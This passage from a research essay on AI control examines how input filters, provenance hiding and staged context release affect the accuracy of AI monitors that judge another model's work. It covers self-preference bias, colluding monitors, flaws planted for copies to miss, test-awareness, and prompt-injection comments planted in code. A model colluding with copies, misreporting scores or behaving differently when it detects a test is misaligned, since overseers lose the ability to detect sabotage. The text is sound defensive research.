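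Some of the remaining excess may not be recognition either. When both models are wrong, their answers can differ, and a judge might favour its own because it still rates that answer as correct. Roytburg and colleagues partly tested this by keeping only the cases where both models gave the same wrong final answer, so that only the reasoning differed. On average across mathematics, programming and general knowledge, Llama-3.3-70B still preferred its own version by 13.5 points, Qwen2.5-32B by 11.8 and Qwen2.5-72B by 7.9. The other eight judges showed no positive excess. So the way an answer is written or argued does affect the preferences of a few of the larger models, and paraphrasing might remove that effect.

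The control could make the remaining bias look too small, because another model's answer can be worse than the reference answer and still be better than the judge's. This is a particular concern for the news summaries, where GPT-4's excess was −18 and −23 points on the two sets of articles. The replacement summaries came from models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B, which are newer than GPT-4 and may have written better ones. The researchers checked for this problem across their data and found that judges and their replacements had similar success rates overall, with a correlation of 0.85. They acknowledge that subjective tasks remain the hardest to match.

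### Differences between judges

Other recent studies also find raw self-preference figures unreliable, but they do not find that the bias is always small. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two other models had rated almost equally good. They compared how often a judge firmly chose its own answer with how often it firmly chose a given answer when both answers came from other models. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three showed no significant bias either way. Scores ranged from +0.31 for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

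A monitor can get a positive score without recognising its own work, for example if it likes long answers and also writes them. This matters little to a developer choosing a filter, since rewriting every output to a similar length and style would reduce the bias in either case. But if a negative score means that a monitor is harsher on its own style than on others, hiding that style could make it more lenient towards a copy's work.

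*PRIMEAPE* (2026) measures self-preference after subtracting both human raters' preferences and the biases of six unrelated judges. Self-preference remained positive for most pairings of a judge with a model from its own family, so stricter controls do not always eliminate the effect.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed the models' own writing altogether, which a paraphraser cannot do. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 ready-made sentences, and did so 30 times. The selections did not reflect the models' writing style because the models wrote nothing that was judged, but a simple classifier still identified which of the ten models had made a selection 50.7% of the time.

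The judges rated one selection at a time from 1 to 7. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores, Kimi K2.6 by more than a point. But nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. Chae and colleagues then adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. After these changes, the average self-preference was 0.003 points.

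This is encouraging for filters, because it suggests that current models do not automatically favour their own choices when the style is gone. It also counts against a simple version of the shared-belief account, since a model might be expected to like the story elements it would have picked. However, choosing story elements has no right answer, so a judge can score a selection highly even if it would have chosen differently, whereas a judge of facts or code has to decide that one answer is wrong. The average also hides large differences between the judges, which matter because a developer relies on a particular monitor. When Chae and colleagues told each judge that a selection was its own, the scores went up regardless of who had made it, so a filter that hides style achieves little if the monitor learns who the author is some other way.

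### What the monitor and the policy model have in common

Rewriting cannot remove a mistaken assumption that a policy model and its monitor share. Suppose both models have learned that a library function makes user input safe, when it fails on some inputs. The policy model uses the function in a patch, with a note that the input is now safe. A faithful filter can reword the note and rename every variable, but it keeps the function and the claim. The monitor then approves the patch despite its unfamiliar style, because it would have used the same function.

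A shared blind spot is worse in one respect, since there may be no claim for anyone to question. If both models tend to overlook what happens at exactly €10,000, the policy model can write the faulty comparison and the monitor can pass it without either noticing the error. Roytburg and colleagues attribute a large share of measured self-preference to uncertainty, and that share may include many errors of this kind. Classifying them as confusion instead of favouritism improves the science, but it doesn't stop the faulty patch from going into use.

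These failures are unintentional, unlike deliberate sabotage. A policy model that plants a flaw has already identified it, so a copy can probably find it too. The exception is when the policy model can predict what its copies will overlook and plants a flaw of that kind. This requires no signal between the models, so a filter has nothing to remove.

Using a different monitor may help when rewriting the input cannot. Mahbub and Feng recommend not using a model to judge its own work, and taking a majority vote among several judges. But a model from another company may still be too similar. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier findings that judges favour other models that function like them. If two models make the same mistakes, a vote between them can produce a confident but wrong verdict. A developer can check for this by giving both models the same tasks and counting how often they fail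 on the same ones.

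## Withholding who wrote the output and for what task

Rewriting every sentence of an output achieves little if a line above it names the model that wrote it. A monitor can learn where an output came from through headers, file paths and the layout of the conversation. The developer's own software adds much of this information, so leaving it out takes less work than paraphrasing and cannot introduce a mistake into the patch. However, the monitor can often use the patch itself to infer what was withheld.

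### Where a monitor finds provenance

| Source | Example | How to withhold it | What may still give it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | A commit's author line | Delete it, or write "the agent" every time | Writing style |
| Position in the conversation | The patch appears as the monitor's own earlier turn | Quote the patch in a new conversation, inside the user's message | Writing style, choice of method |
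| System prompt | Standing instructions that name the agent and its employer | Pass on only the agent's permissions | Names of tools, phrases the agent repeats |
| File name | A folder named after the agent | Replace the identifying part with a placeholder | The subject of the code |
| Timestamp | Forty commits in two minutes | Keep the order and rough intervals, delete the dates | Versions of software libraries |
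| Sign of a test | An invented company with no history | Send real cases and tests through the same filter | An implausible story |

File names and timestamps need care because they can also be evidence. Switching off a log in a folder called "production" is riskier than doing so in "staging", and it is more suspicious if a large payment follows a minute later. The filter should replace only the part that identifies the author or the setting, and keep the order of events.

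The developer can also withhold what the score is for, though a capable monitor might guess. Simulations by Lynch and colleagues included deliberate mislabelling, which suggests that a monitor may have more reason to misreport if it knows that a high score leads to its copy being retrained.

Labels can sway judges that have no plan to collude. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) showed six judges pairs of answers with an invented label after each. They swapped the labels and measured how much more often a judge chose an answer when it had the favoured label. GPT-4o chose a short story 16 percentage points more often when the label named a human author instead of a language model, and for Gemma 3 27B the difference was 45 points. On factual answers, GPT-4o's shift was only 6 points.

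Dates had larger effects. GPT-4o chose a factual answer 30 points more often when it was dated 2025 than when it was dated 1950, and Claude 3 Haiku's choices on stories shifted by 71 points. Neither judge ever mentioned the date in its explanation, so a monitor's stated reasons are a poor guide to whether provenance affected its score. Both models are old, each figure comes from 100 pairs, and no label named the judge as the author.

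A label can also make a model too ready to give up its own view. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, studied models that answer a question, read another model's answer and then answer again. When the two disagreed, conformity was the probability of switching to the other model's answer, and obstinacy was the probability of repeating one's own. In their mathematical model, the difference is

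conformity − obstinacy = [(b₂ − b₁) + (w₂ − w₁)] / n.

Here b₁ and b₂ are the strengths of the model's prior beliefs in its own answer and the other one, w₁ and w₂ are the extra weights it gives to each source, and n is the total weight on all possible answers after the update. Removing the labels should make w₁ and w₂ equal without changing b₁ and b₂. Between copies of one model, b₁ and b₂ should also cancel out on average.

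For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on general-knowledge questions, the difference fell from 0.608 with labels to 0.024 without them. Most of the models that Choi and colleagues tested deferred to the other answer instead of favouring their own. Telling a monitor that "another AI" wrote the patch, instead of a copy of itself, is therefore not neutral, and it is safest not to tell the monitor who wrote it.

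### When the patch is in the monitor's own turn

An output's position in the conversation can matter more than any label. A chat model receives a conversation divided into user turns and its own. If a developer asks a model to fix a bug and then asks in the same conversation whether the fix is safe, the patch appears in the model's own earlier turn.

Khullar and colleagues tested what difference this makes. They presented actions to ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in three ways:

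- Fresh context, the baseline: the action appears in a new conversation, inside the user's message.
- Previous turn: the action appears as the model's own earlier turn, and the user then asks for a rating.
- Same turn: the model writes the action and rates it in a single response.

A more favourable rating than in the fresh context indicates self-attribution bias. The researchers compared ratings of the same action, so its style and quality cannot explain a change in rating, though they might in cases of self-preference.

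The coding tasks used real software issues from SWE-bench, a standard benchmark. For the correctness test, the researchers picked issues that a weaker model had failed to solve, had each model write a patch, and checked it with the project's own tests. For the risk test, they planted code comments, written as if by the project's maintainers, with instructions to do something unsafe, such as writing a database query open to attack. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed those instructions, then asked for a risk rating or whether to approve the patch. The computer-use tasks included 200 prepared situations, half of them phishing or scam emails, and a simulation in which an agent could leak confidential documents from a company's email.

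Khullar and colleagues measured accuracy on the correctness test by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of broken patches the monitor would flag against the share of working patches it would flag, at every possible threshold. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a better rating than a randomly chosen broken one, counting ties as half. A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores 0.5 on average.

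The AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated its patch in a fresh context, 0.92 when the patch was from a previous turn, and 0.89 when it rated the patch in the same turn. About 1 in 100 pairs of a working and a broken patch were ranked in the wrong order in a fresh context, compared with 11 in 100 in the same turn. Ratings rose more for broken patches than for working ones, so the two groups were closer together. A different threshold cannot recover the drop in AUROC, because the AUROC covers every threshold.

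In one setting, a monitor was five times as likely to approve a patch that followed a planted instruction. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a real document leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason had no consistent effect on the bias.

### Why tests on fixed examples miss the bias

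The bias was strongest when a model rated something it had just written. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code, which the conversation presented as Sonnet's own, its AUROC was 0.99 in both the previous-turn and same-turn formats, compared with the 0.92 and 0.89 above for GPT-5 rating its own code. The two results differ in rater as well as authorship, so on their own they might only show that Sonnet is less prone to the bias. But when the models rated one another's patches, the inflated ratings were concentrated where the rater and the author were the same model.

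Code by another model, pasted into the monitor's turn, apparently doesn't get the same inflated ratings, which suggests that the format doesn't simply make models more lenient. Khullar and colleagues suspect that a model recognises its own answer in some way, and that having produced it works like a commitment that biases the later rating, but they have not identified the mechanism.

Developers usually test monitors on fixed examples that other models or people wrote. Suppose a developer flags every patch that its monitor rates below 5 for correctness. In the test, broken patches by other authors get an average rating of 3, so the monitor catches most of them. In use, the monitor reviews patches it has just written, and the broken ones get an average of 6, so most of them pass even though the threshold worked in the test. A fair test has to use patches the monitor has just written, including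 broken ones.

Fixed examples don't always hide the bias, since ratings of the 200 computer-use situations, all prepared in advance, still shifted when the action appeared as the model's own. But the study excluded cases where a model denied having taken the harmful action. Such a model would probably have rated the action harshly, so the shift may look larger than it was. The study also used simple prompts and short conversations, so its results may not carry over to an agent that has worked for hours, or to the rare cases in which a model does something extremely harmful unprompted.

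### Changing the wording or changing the structure

In tests by Khullar and colleagues, telling the model that it was the author did not by itself cause the bias, so deleting "you wrote this" from a prompt may achieve much less than moving the patch out of the monitor's own turn.

A separate monitor that reads the patch inside a user's message already has this protection, but can lose it if the developer's software passes along the whole conversation in its original format, because the policy model's turns then appear as the monitor's own. The software should instead quote the conversation as text inside one user message. This takes more compute than a follow-up question, since the model cannot reuse the processing it has already done on the conversation.

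Labels are still worth removing because they shifted verdicts in the studies by Chae and colleagues and by Shahriar and colleagues, and because deleting a name takes almost no effort. The self-attribution study found a near-zero effect, but that figure is an average over one kind of task.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models correct an error when it comes from someone else but often miss the same error in their own output. It measured this blind spot at 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), the average over fourteen open models was 64.5%, and adding the word "Wait" reduced it by 89.3%. A small change in wording can therefore help a great deal when it prompts an honest model to look again, but a colluding monitor could look again and still approve the patch.

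Moving work to a fresh conversation does not always produce a measurable gain. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 programs, documents and scripts, planted five errors in each, and had the same model review them. Reviews in a fresh session had an F1 score of 28.6%, compared with 27.1% for one review in the original session, a difference that could easily be chance. The only clear gain was over a second review in the original session, which scored 21.7%.

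An earlier version of the study also reported a significant advantage over the single review. That advantage disappeared when Song averaged over repeated runs and excluded one run whose records he could not verify. But the model had written the material and not the planted errors, so this is close to the kind of test that tends to miss self-attribution bias.

### Hiding that a case is a test

A monitor that can tell tests from real work could be strict in tests and lenient on real work. Small cues can change how current models behave. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) tested four models in six languages. Stating openly that a conversation was a safety evaluation changed behaviour on harmful prompts by 13.8 points. A cue in the metadata changed it by 9.0 points, and a notice that the company logs responses to improve its service changed it by only 2.5.

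Telling a model that a case is real does not solve the problem, because it can also make the model more cautious. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) added different sentences to harmful requests. On average, the 35 open models they tested complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% of those with a warning that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% of those with a statement that the situation was real.

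Standardising the format should help more, because models often use it to recognise a test. Nayan and colleagues asked 37 open models to sort conversations into tests and real use. The best model had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. On prompts where the format no longer matched the purpose, the best score was 0.622, and one Gemma model's score fell from 0.676 to 0.508, which is close to guessing.

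A model may retain some information about the setting internally even when its answers no longer reflect it. In the same study, some rewrites made models worse than chance at recognising a test, yet a simple classifier applied to their internal activity still separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC above 0.98. The paper cites earlier work in which such classifiers mostly detected format, so the figure could overstate how well the models internally distinguished tests from real use. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) also found an internal distinction between tests and real use in every model it examined. These models were mostly small, and a frontier monitor may be better at spotting tests.

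The developer should send real and test cases through the same filter, so that names, dates and layout look alike. The filter should remove details such as a customer's name from real cases, since otherwise the lack of such details would identify a case as a test. The filter cannot make an implausible test scenario plausible, but planting a harmful change in a copy of real work avoids much of that problem.

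### Blind examination in forensic science

Forensic laboratories have a similar problem with human examiners. An analyst who knows that a suspect has confessed may see a match in an unclear sample. In *Sequential Unmasking*, Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008) proposed splitting the work on DNA evidence between two people. A case manager knows the case and decides what to test. The analyst at first sees only the crime scene sample, and records which genetic variants it contains, how many people contributed, and which variants would include or exclude a person.

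The analyst then receives the DNA profiles of people whose DNA is expected in the sample, such as the victim, and calculates how many people in the population would fit the remaining DNA. The analyst sees a suspect's profile only after recording that figure.

In later versions, examiners may revise their first analysis only within limits and should document every revision, as *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains. Dror and Kukucka (2021), in *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)*, extended the method to expert decisions in general. Their version gives experts the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information first, so a pathologist examines the body before reading about the case. The FBI's laboratory also moved towards a fixed sequence after it wrongly matched a fingerprint to an American lawyer, Brandon Mayfield. *Biased and Biasing*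 cites an official inquiry that blamed the error partly on circular reasoning.

Good evidence shows that context can change an expert's verdict. According to *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found 29 studies showing confirmation bias across 14 forensic disciplines.

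Many of the original experiments were small. In one, six fingerprint experts changed 5 of 24 earlier matches and 1 of 24 earlier exclusions. In a 1984 experiment that Krane and colleagues cite, twelve people trained to examine documents studied signatures on three forged cheques. Six received biasing information and handwriting from one suspect, and four of them wrongly concluded that the suspect had signed. The other six received handwriting from three suspects and no biasing information, and all of them correctly ruled out all three. Because the groups also differed in the number of suspects, the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the biasing information.

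Two forensic scientists objected at the time. Jeffrey Wells pointed out that nobody knew how common the bias was in DNA work, so nobody would know whether the new procedure had helped. Brent Ostrum noted that several of the cited studies used students, and that one with 180 mental health experts had found no significant bias. Krane and colleagues replied that the procedure cost almost nothing and that waiting for proof would be unwise. Their reply is a reasonable case for adopting an inexpensive precaution, but it doesn't show how much staged release improves accuracy.

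### Releasing context after a first verdict

The main objection to withholding context is that whether an action is harmful can depend on that context. Switching off a security log, for example, could be sabotage or what the user asked for. When Anthropic tried showing its auto mode classifier only the agent's actions, this version missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked things that users had plainly requested, so the company restored the users' messages. The classifier became standard on several of the company's plans in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

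Forensic scientists have had the same argument about whether context makes decisions more accurate, and some laboratories withhold only what is irrelevant to the task. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* gives a formal test. Let H be the hypothesis under examination, A the alternative and E the evidence. Context C is irrelevant if

p(E | H) = p(E | H, C) and p(E | A) = p(E | A, C).

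Suppose a monitor is judging whether a patch is sabotage or honest work, and that half of all sabotaged patches switch off a log but only 1% of honest ones do. Finding a line that does this then multiplies the odds of sabotage by 50. But the strength of this evidence depends on what the user asked for. If the user asked for the log to be off, almost every patch would switch it off, honest or not, so the line would be almost no evidence either way.

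The author's name mostly affects how likely sabotage seems before anyone reads the patch. The developer can account for that when setting the threshold, so the monitor doesn't need the name. The name would help if the model had a known habit, such as often leaving logs off by mistake, because that would make a line that leaves logs off more likely in honest work.

The monitor's input needs to show whether an instruction came from a person. When one agent delegates work to another, its instruction appears where a user's message normally would, so the task looks as if a person authorised it. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over. A filter can replace names with roles such as "user" and "agent", but it should keep those roles distinct.

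Even relevant context can bias a verdict, which is the reason for releasing it in stages. For a monitor, the procedure could be:

1. The monitor reads the filtered patch without the request. It records a score, its concerns, and what would settle each one, such as "harmless if the user asked for the log to be off".
2. A program releases the user's request and the agent's permissions, with names removed.
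3. The monitor records a second score and gives a reason for any change.
4. If the score has fallen below the threshold without the new information settling the recorded concern, the patch goes to a person.

The second stage must cover every patch, including those with a low first score, and the monitor must be able to raise its score at that stage. The bank's function that lets transfers of exactly €10,000 skip approval, for example, looks harmless until the monitor reads the bank's rule.

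The developer should also give the second stage to a new instance of the monitor and quote the first verdict in the user's message, because the monitor might defend a verdict that appears as its own earlier turn. Unlike a human examiner, a model can judge the same patch separately with and without the context, and the difference between the scores shows how much the context mattered.

Nobody seems to have tested staged release on an AI monitor. If the released context contains a collusion signal, a colluding monitor could still lower its score at the second stage, but only after recording its concerns. A monitor that recognises work by a copy of itself from the patch alone could give a low score from the start.

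## What the monitor loses in accuracy

Deleting comments, rewording a note and withholding a request all remove information that an honest monitor could have used. Losing this information can never help an ideal monitor, but it sometimes helps real models, because some of what a filter removes would have distracted or misled them.

### Why an ideal monitor cannot gain

Let H be whether an output is harmful, X the original output and Y the filtered version. The mutual information I(H; X) measures in bits how much X reveals about H on average. If the filter makes Y from X alone, perhaps with some random choices, the data-processing inequality states that

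I(H; Y) ≤ I(H; X).

In plain words, processing an output cannot add information about whether it is harmful, and that includes the monitor's own analysis.

The two sides are equal if the filter discards only information that is irrelevant to H, as in the faithful rewrite of the bank's approval function.

The inequality measures information in bits, but a developer cares about decisions. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved a matching result for decisions. One source of information is at least as useful as another for every possible decision exactly when someone could produce the second from the first by deleting, scrambling or otherwise processing it. One direction of the proof is easy, because an ideal monitor with the original output could run the filter itself and make the same decision it would have made from the filtered version, so it never has to do worse with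 the original.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 patches are harmful. A comment contradicts the code in 8 of the harmful patches and 50 of the harmless ones, and the monitor has no other evidence. Suppose missing a harmful patch is as bad as having to do 50 human reviews. If the monitor flags every contradiction, people review 58 patches and 2 harmful ones get through, for a total loss equivalent to 158 reviews. If the filter deletes the comments, the monitor must treat all the patches alike. Flagging none gives a loss of 500 and flagging all gives a loss of 1,000, so the filter raises the lowest possible loss from 158 to 500.

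Blackwell's result applies to a decision-maker that uses its information perfectly to pursue its own goals. A colluding monitor's goals differ from the developer's, so the developer may be better off when that monitor has less information. An honest monitor that uses its information perfectly gains nothing from filtering and may do worse.

### Why a real monitor can gain

Measuring information in bits doesn't account for how hard it is to use. An encrypted patch contains as much information as a readable one, but a monitor without the key can do nothing with it. A filter that prints tangled code in a standard layout adds no information, but it spares the monitor some work that the monitor might have done badly.

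A model can also give misleading material too much weight. A comment that reads "correct code" made judge models miss more errors, though an ideal monitor would give it very little weight because anyone can write such a comment.

Models do not always follow instructions about how to weigh what they read. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested whether 13 models could adjust to different definitions of safety, for example by treating a question about wine as unsafe under a policy that forbids alcohol. The models mostly kept to their default standards of what is unsafe. A monitor may likewise keep reacting to a cue it has been instructed to ignore.

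### What a judge needs to see

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), who work for the company Hosho, measured how much worse a judge performs when it cannot see the material a text was supposed to be consistent with. In one example, a user asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. An assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain the answer. In three separate runs, a judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong. When it also saw the passages, it flagged the reply because one passage gave a price range per square foot.

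The main test used 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Kumar and colleagues scored the judges by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims that a judge flags and the share of supported claims that it leaves alone. Guessing scores 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

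The judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, whose prices differ by a factor of 10 to 17. The best judge without the document did far worse than the worst judge with it. A developer therefore shouldn't count on a more capable monitor to make up for evidence the filter removes, although three judges are too few to show that no model could.

For a coding agent, the equivalent of the document is whatever the patch has to respect, such as the user's request, the surrounding code and the agent's permissions. The study didn't change the judged text, so it doesn't show how much paraphrasing or stripping that text would reduce accuracy. Balanced accuracy also weights false positives and false negatives equally, while a monitor needs a very low false-positive rate. With the document, a judge wrongly flagged 15% of supported claims, down from 43% without it. At that rate,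 a monitor would still flag about 150 of every 1,000 harmless patches.

A judge can find almost as many errors when it sees only a small part of the source. On 166 answers to questions, Kumar and colleagues showed a judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source. The judge kept 98% of its recall, the share of real errors it found (0.908, compared with 0.927 with the full source). However, its false positives rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, so the test did not meet the criterion the team had set in advance. When they instead removed those sentences and kept the other 89%, false positives nearly tripled.

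A filter could therefore remove most of the surrounding material with little loss of accuracy if it kept the right tenth. Choosing that tenth is harder for code, where a patch may be harmful because of a file that shares no words with it. A policy model that knew how the filter chose what to keep could also put the evidence in material the filter would remove. Keeping too much reduces accuracy less than removing the evidence does. When the team mixed the true source with up to ten irrelevant documents, the judge's recall fell by only 2 to 5 points.

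To separate the effects of different inputs, the team tested judges with and without the question, the source and a list of requirements defining what counted as an error, in every combination. They then calculated each input's Shapley value, which is the average of what it added over every order of adding the inputs. The source accounted for the whole gain in recall, 0.322. Stating the requirements cut false positives the most, by 3.59 per error-free answer. Showing the question improved neither measure. The team chose this three-input analysis after seeing the results, because its advance prediction, which also covered the type of judge, had failed.

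A user's request to a coding agent usually contains both a question and requirements. "Write a function that decides which transfers can skip approval" is like the question in this study, and "transfers of €10,000 or more cannot" is a requirement. If these results carry over to code, the filter most needs to keep the requirement.

Hiding requirements from the monitor can also make an agent's work worse if the agent revises it in response to the monitor's verdict. In an exploratory run on 300 responses, Kumar and colleagues removed the requirements on format, length and similar features from the user's request before the judge read it. When the models revised their responses to satisfy the judge, the share of requirements met fell by 8.0 points. The revisions fixed 28 failures but broke 66 requirements that the original responses had met. When the same models revised their work without a judge's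 report, the share rose by 5.9 points. So a developer who withholds an agent's standing instructions to hide the agent's identity should still give the monitor the requirements they contain.

These results call for some caution. Of the 81 predictions the team tested, 32 met their threshold and 50 went in the predicted direction. The team recorded the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders could not check when it wrote them. The recall figures also depend on a small language model that judged whether a complaint matched a marked error. In an earlier comparison, the source raised recall by 26 points under this method, but the gain disappeared under a stricter one. The test on 1,100 claims is more reliable because it used people's labels directly.

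### When extra material makes a judge worse

In two cases in the same study, a judge did better with less to read. In the first, the judge looked for errors in 632 sentences from news summaries. It could see the original article, a correct human-written summary, both, or neither. The middle two columns of figures are percentages.

| Shown with the sentences | Errors flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
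|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93 | 80 | 0.565 |
| Article | 84 | 31 | 0.769 |
| Correct summary | 95 | 85 | 0.552 |
| Article and correct summary | 93 | 70 | 0.618 |

Adding a correct summary to the article undid most of the article's benefit. The judge apparently treated facts missing from the summary as errors, even when the article supported them. An ideal judge would have ignored the summary once it had the article.

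On questions with only one right answer, seeing a correct answer raised the judge's balanced accuracy by about 0.05, even when it already had the source. Most coding tasks have many acceptable solutions, so showing the monitor a trusted model's version of a patch could lead it to flag honest patches that merely take a different approach.

In the second case, the judge had to check short factual answers without the source. Hiding the question raised its balanced accuracy by 0.145, although Kumar and colleagues had expected it to do worse. The judge wrongly flagged 54% of correct answers when it saw the question and 20% when it did not. The researchers suspect that the question led the judge to produce its own answer and then mark down any other, but the two prompts also differed in wording, so the cause is uncertain. The result still gives some support to staged release, in which the monitor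 reads a patch before it sees the request.

### Rewording one step or deleting the reasoning

A second study from October 2026 comes closer to testing a paraphrasing filter. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined tests in which a judge reads the record of an agent's failed run and names the step that caused the failure. Some of the runs came from an agent playing a text game about household tasks. Each run had 30 steps, and the test's creators had introduced an error at one of them. In one run, the agent decided it was ready to put a book on the sofa, although it had not found the book.

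Xu and Gao used 285 of these records for a paraphrase test. DeepSeek V4 Pro was shown only the agent's reasoning at the faulty step and reworded it. As a control, it separately reworded the reasoning at the previous step. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each judge named the right step.

| Judge | Original | Faulty step reworded | Previous step reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 61.1 | 62.5 | 59.3 |
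| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58.6 | 58.9 | 58.2 |

Rewording the faulty step did not detectably change either judge's accuracy. The 95% interval for the effect ran from −2.2 to +4.9 points for GPT-4.1 and from −2.7 to +3.5 for Claude Sonnet 5, so the test could have missed a loss of 2 points. Xu and Gao reviewed 60 of the paraphrases and rated 56 as equivalent to the original and the other 4 as slightly different.

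This is encouraging for careful paraphrasing, but it doesn't show that rewriting a whole transcript is harmless. Each test changed one passage and left the other steps, the agent's actions and the game's replies in their original words. A filter that rewrote everything would have many more chances to lose a detail, and the judge would have no original text to compare with the altered text. The light rewording also hid little, since a simple classifier trained on the original wording still found the faulty step in 273 of the 285 reworded records.

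Deleting the reasoning lowered accuracy far more. On the full set of 311 records, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 58.8% to 15.1%, Claude Sonnet 5's from 57.2% to 15.1%, and a third judge, o3's, from 56.3% to 10.6%. Removing only the field names, which label the parts of each step, changed accuracy by between −1.6 and +3.2 points, and none of those changes was statistically significant.

Anthropic's auto mode seems to suggest the opposite, since its classifier did better without the agent's prose. The likely reason is that the evidence appears in different places in the two tasks. In the household game, walking to the sofa is a normal action, and the mistake shows only in the agent's belief that it has the book. The auto mode classifier has to decide whether the user allowed an action, which it can often tell from the action and the user's messages. A filter that deletes an agent's explanations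 may therefore help a monitor spot forbidden actions but make it worse at spotting bad reasoning.

Accuracy may fall after filtering because the monitor relied on a shortcut that the filter disrupted, even if the filter removed no evidence. In the household game, the recorded reasoning happened to stop right after the error. Xu and Gao trained two small models on the labelled records, and both named the right step at least 99.7% of the time. When harmless reasoning followed the error, the models' accuracy dropped by 31 to 99 points. A developer who trains a monitor on unfiltered examples could likewise see a misleadingly high score, then a similar drop after adding a filter.

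Some simpler checkers perform poorly on paraphrased text. Kumar and colleagues tested a small entailment model, which only determines whether one statement follows from another. In text that stayed close to its source, it found about as many errors as a large language model did. Summaries restate their source in new words, and the model flagged 96% of faulty summaries but also 92% of correct ones. A developer who uses such a model to compare an agent's note with a log should give it the original note, which needs no filtering because the model is trusted.

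### How style affects safety judges

Safety judges are models that decide whether a response is harmful. Unlike monitors, they mostly look for dangerous or offensive content rather than sabotage, but several studies have measured how changing only a response's wording or style affects their judgments.

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 responses, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports or stories. People labelled the new versions without seeing the old labels, and the two sets of labels matched almost perfectly. In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of harmful responses the judge missed, and the second is the percentage of harmless ones it flagged.

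| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12 / 22 | 14 / 16 | 24 / 20 | 36 / 14 |
| ShieldGemma | 50 / 10 | 48 / 10 | 52 / 8 | 70 / 4 |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4 / 12 | 2 / 12 | 4 / 16 | 2 / 18 |
| WildGuard | 2 / 12 | 2 / 10 | 2 / 10 | 12 / 6 |

Turning responses into stories made three of the judges more lenient. HarmBench's judge missed 12 more of the 50 harmful responses but wrongly flagged 4 fewer of the harmless ones. A new threshold could correct only part of this leniency, because the average of the judge's two error rates also rose, from 17% to 25%. Putting responses into bullet points made every judge more accurate, but only by one or two responses in 100. A rewriter should therefore write plainly, as coding agents usually do in their notes.

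Changes in layout may affect a monitor's accuracy more than changes in wording. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on benchmarks covering safety, misuse, persuasion and agents' behaviour. Among other tests, it paraphrased the responses or changed only their blank lines, spaces and indentation. The judges handled paraphrase most consistently, while layout changes produced their lowest average scores on most of the benchmarks. This suggests that putting everything the monitor sees into one layout could make it more consistent, but the developer would need to check that it performs well with that layout.

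The results are preliminary because most tests used about ten samples. The judges were much more consistent when they answered yes or no than when they graded essays from 1 to 6. Gemini's worst result on paraphrases came from the essays, where it matched the expected grade only 40% of the time. A monitor that gives scores from 0 to 100 will probably change its exact score often, but this affects the outcome only when the score crosses the threshold.

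Pinneri and Louizos (2025) found in *Guarding the Meaning* that paraphrasing a response can reverse even a confident verdict. They tested six guard models, which are small models that screen another model's responses. At least one paraphrase in a set reversed the verdict for between 36% and 75% of the responses that a guard had confidently rated unsafe, but for under 1% of those it had confidently rated safe. In a monitor, a reversal from unsafe to safe would turn a correct alarm into a miss.

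The risk from a single paraphrase is lower than those figures suggest. If a set contained ten paraphrases and each reversed the verdict independently, a 50% chance of at least one reversal would mean about a 7% chance for each. The study measured consistency, not accuracy, so some reversals may have corrected a false alarm. For example, one guard scored the harmless refusal "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" as unsafe. A small 2024 model, Qwen 1.5 4B, both wrote the paraphrases and checked that they kept their meaning.

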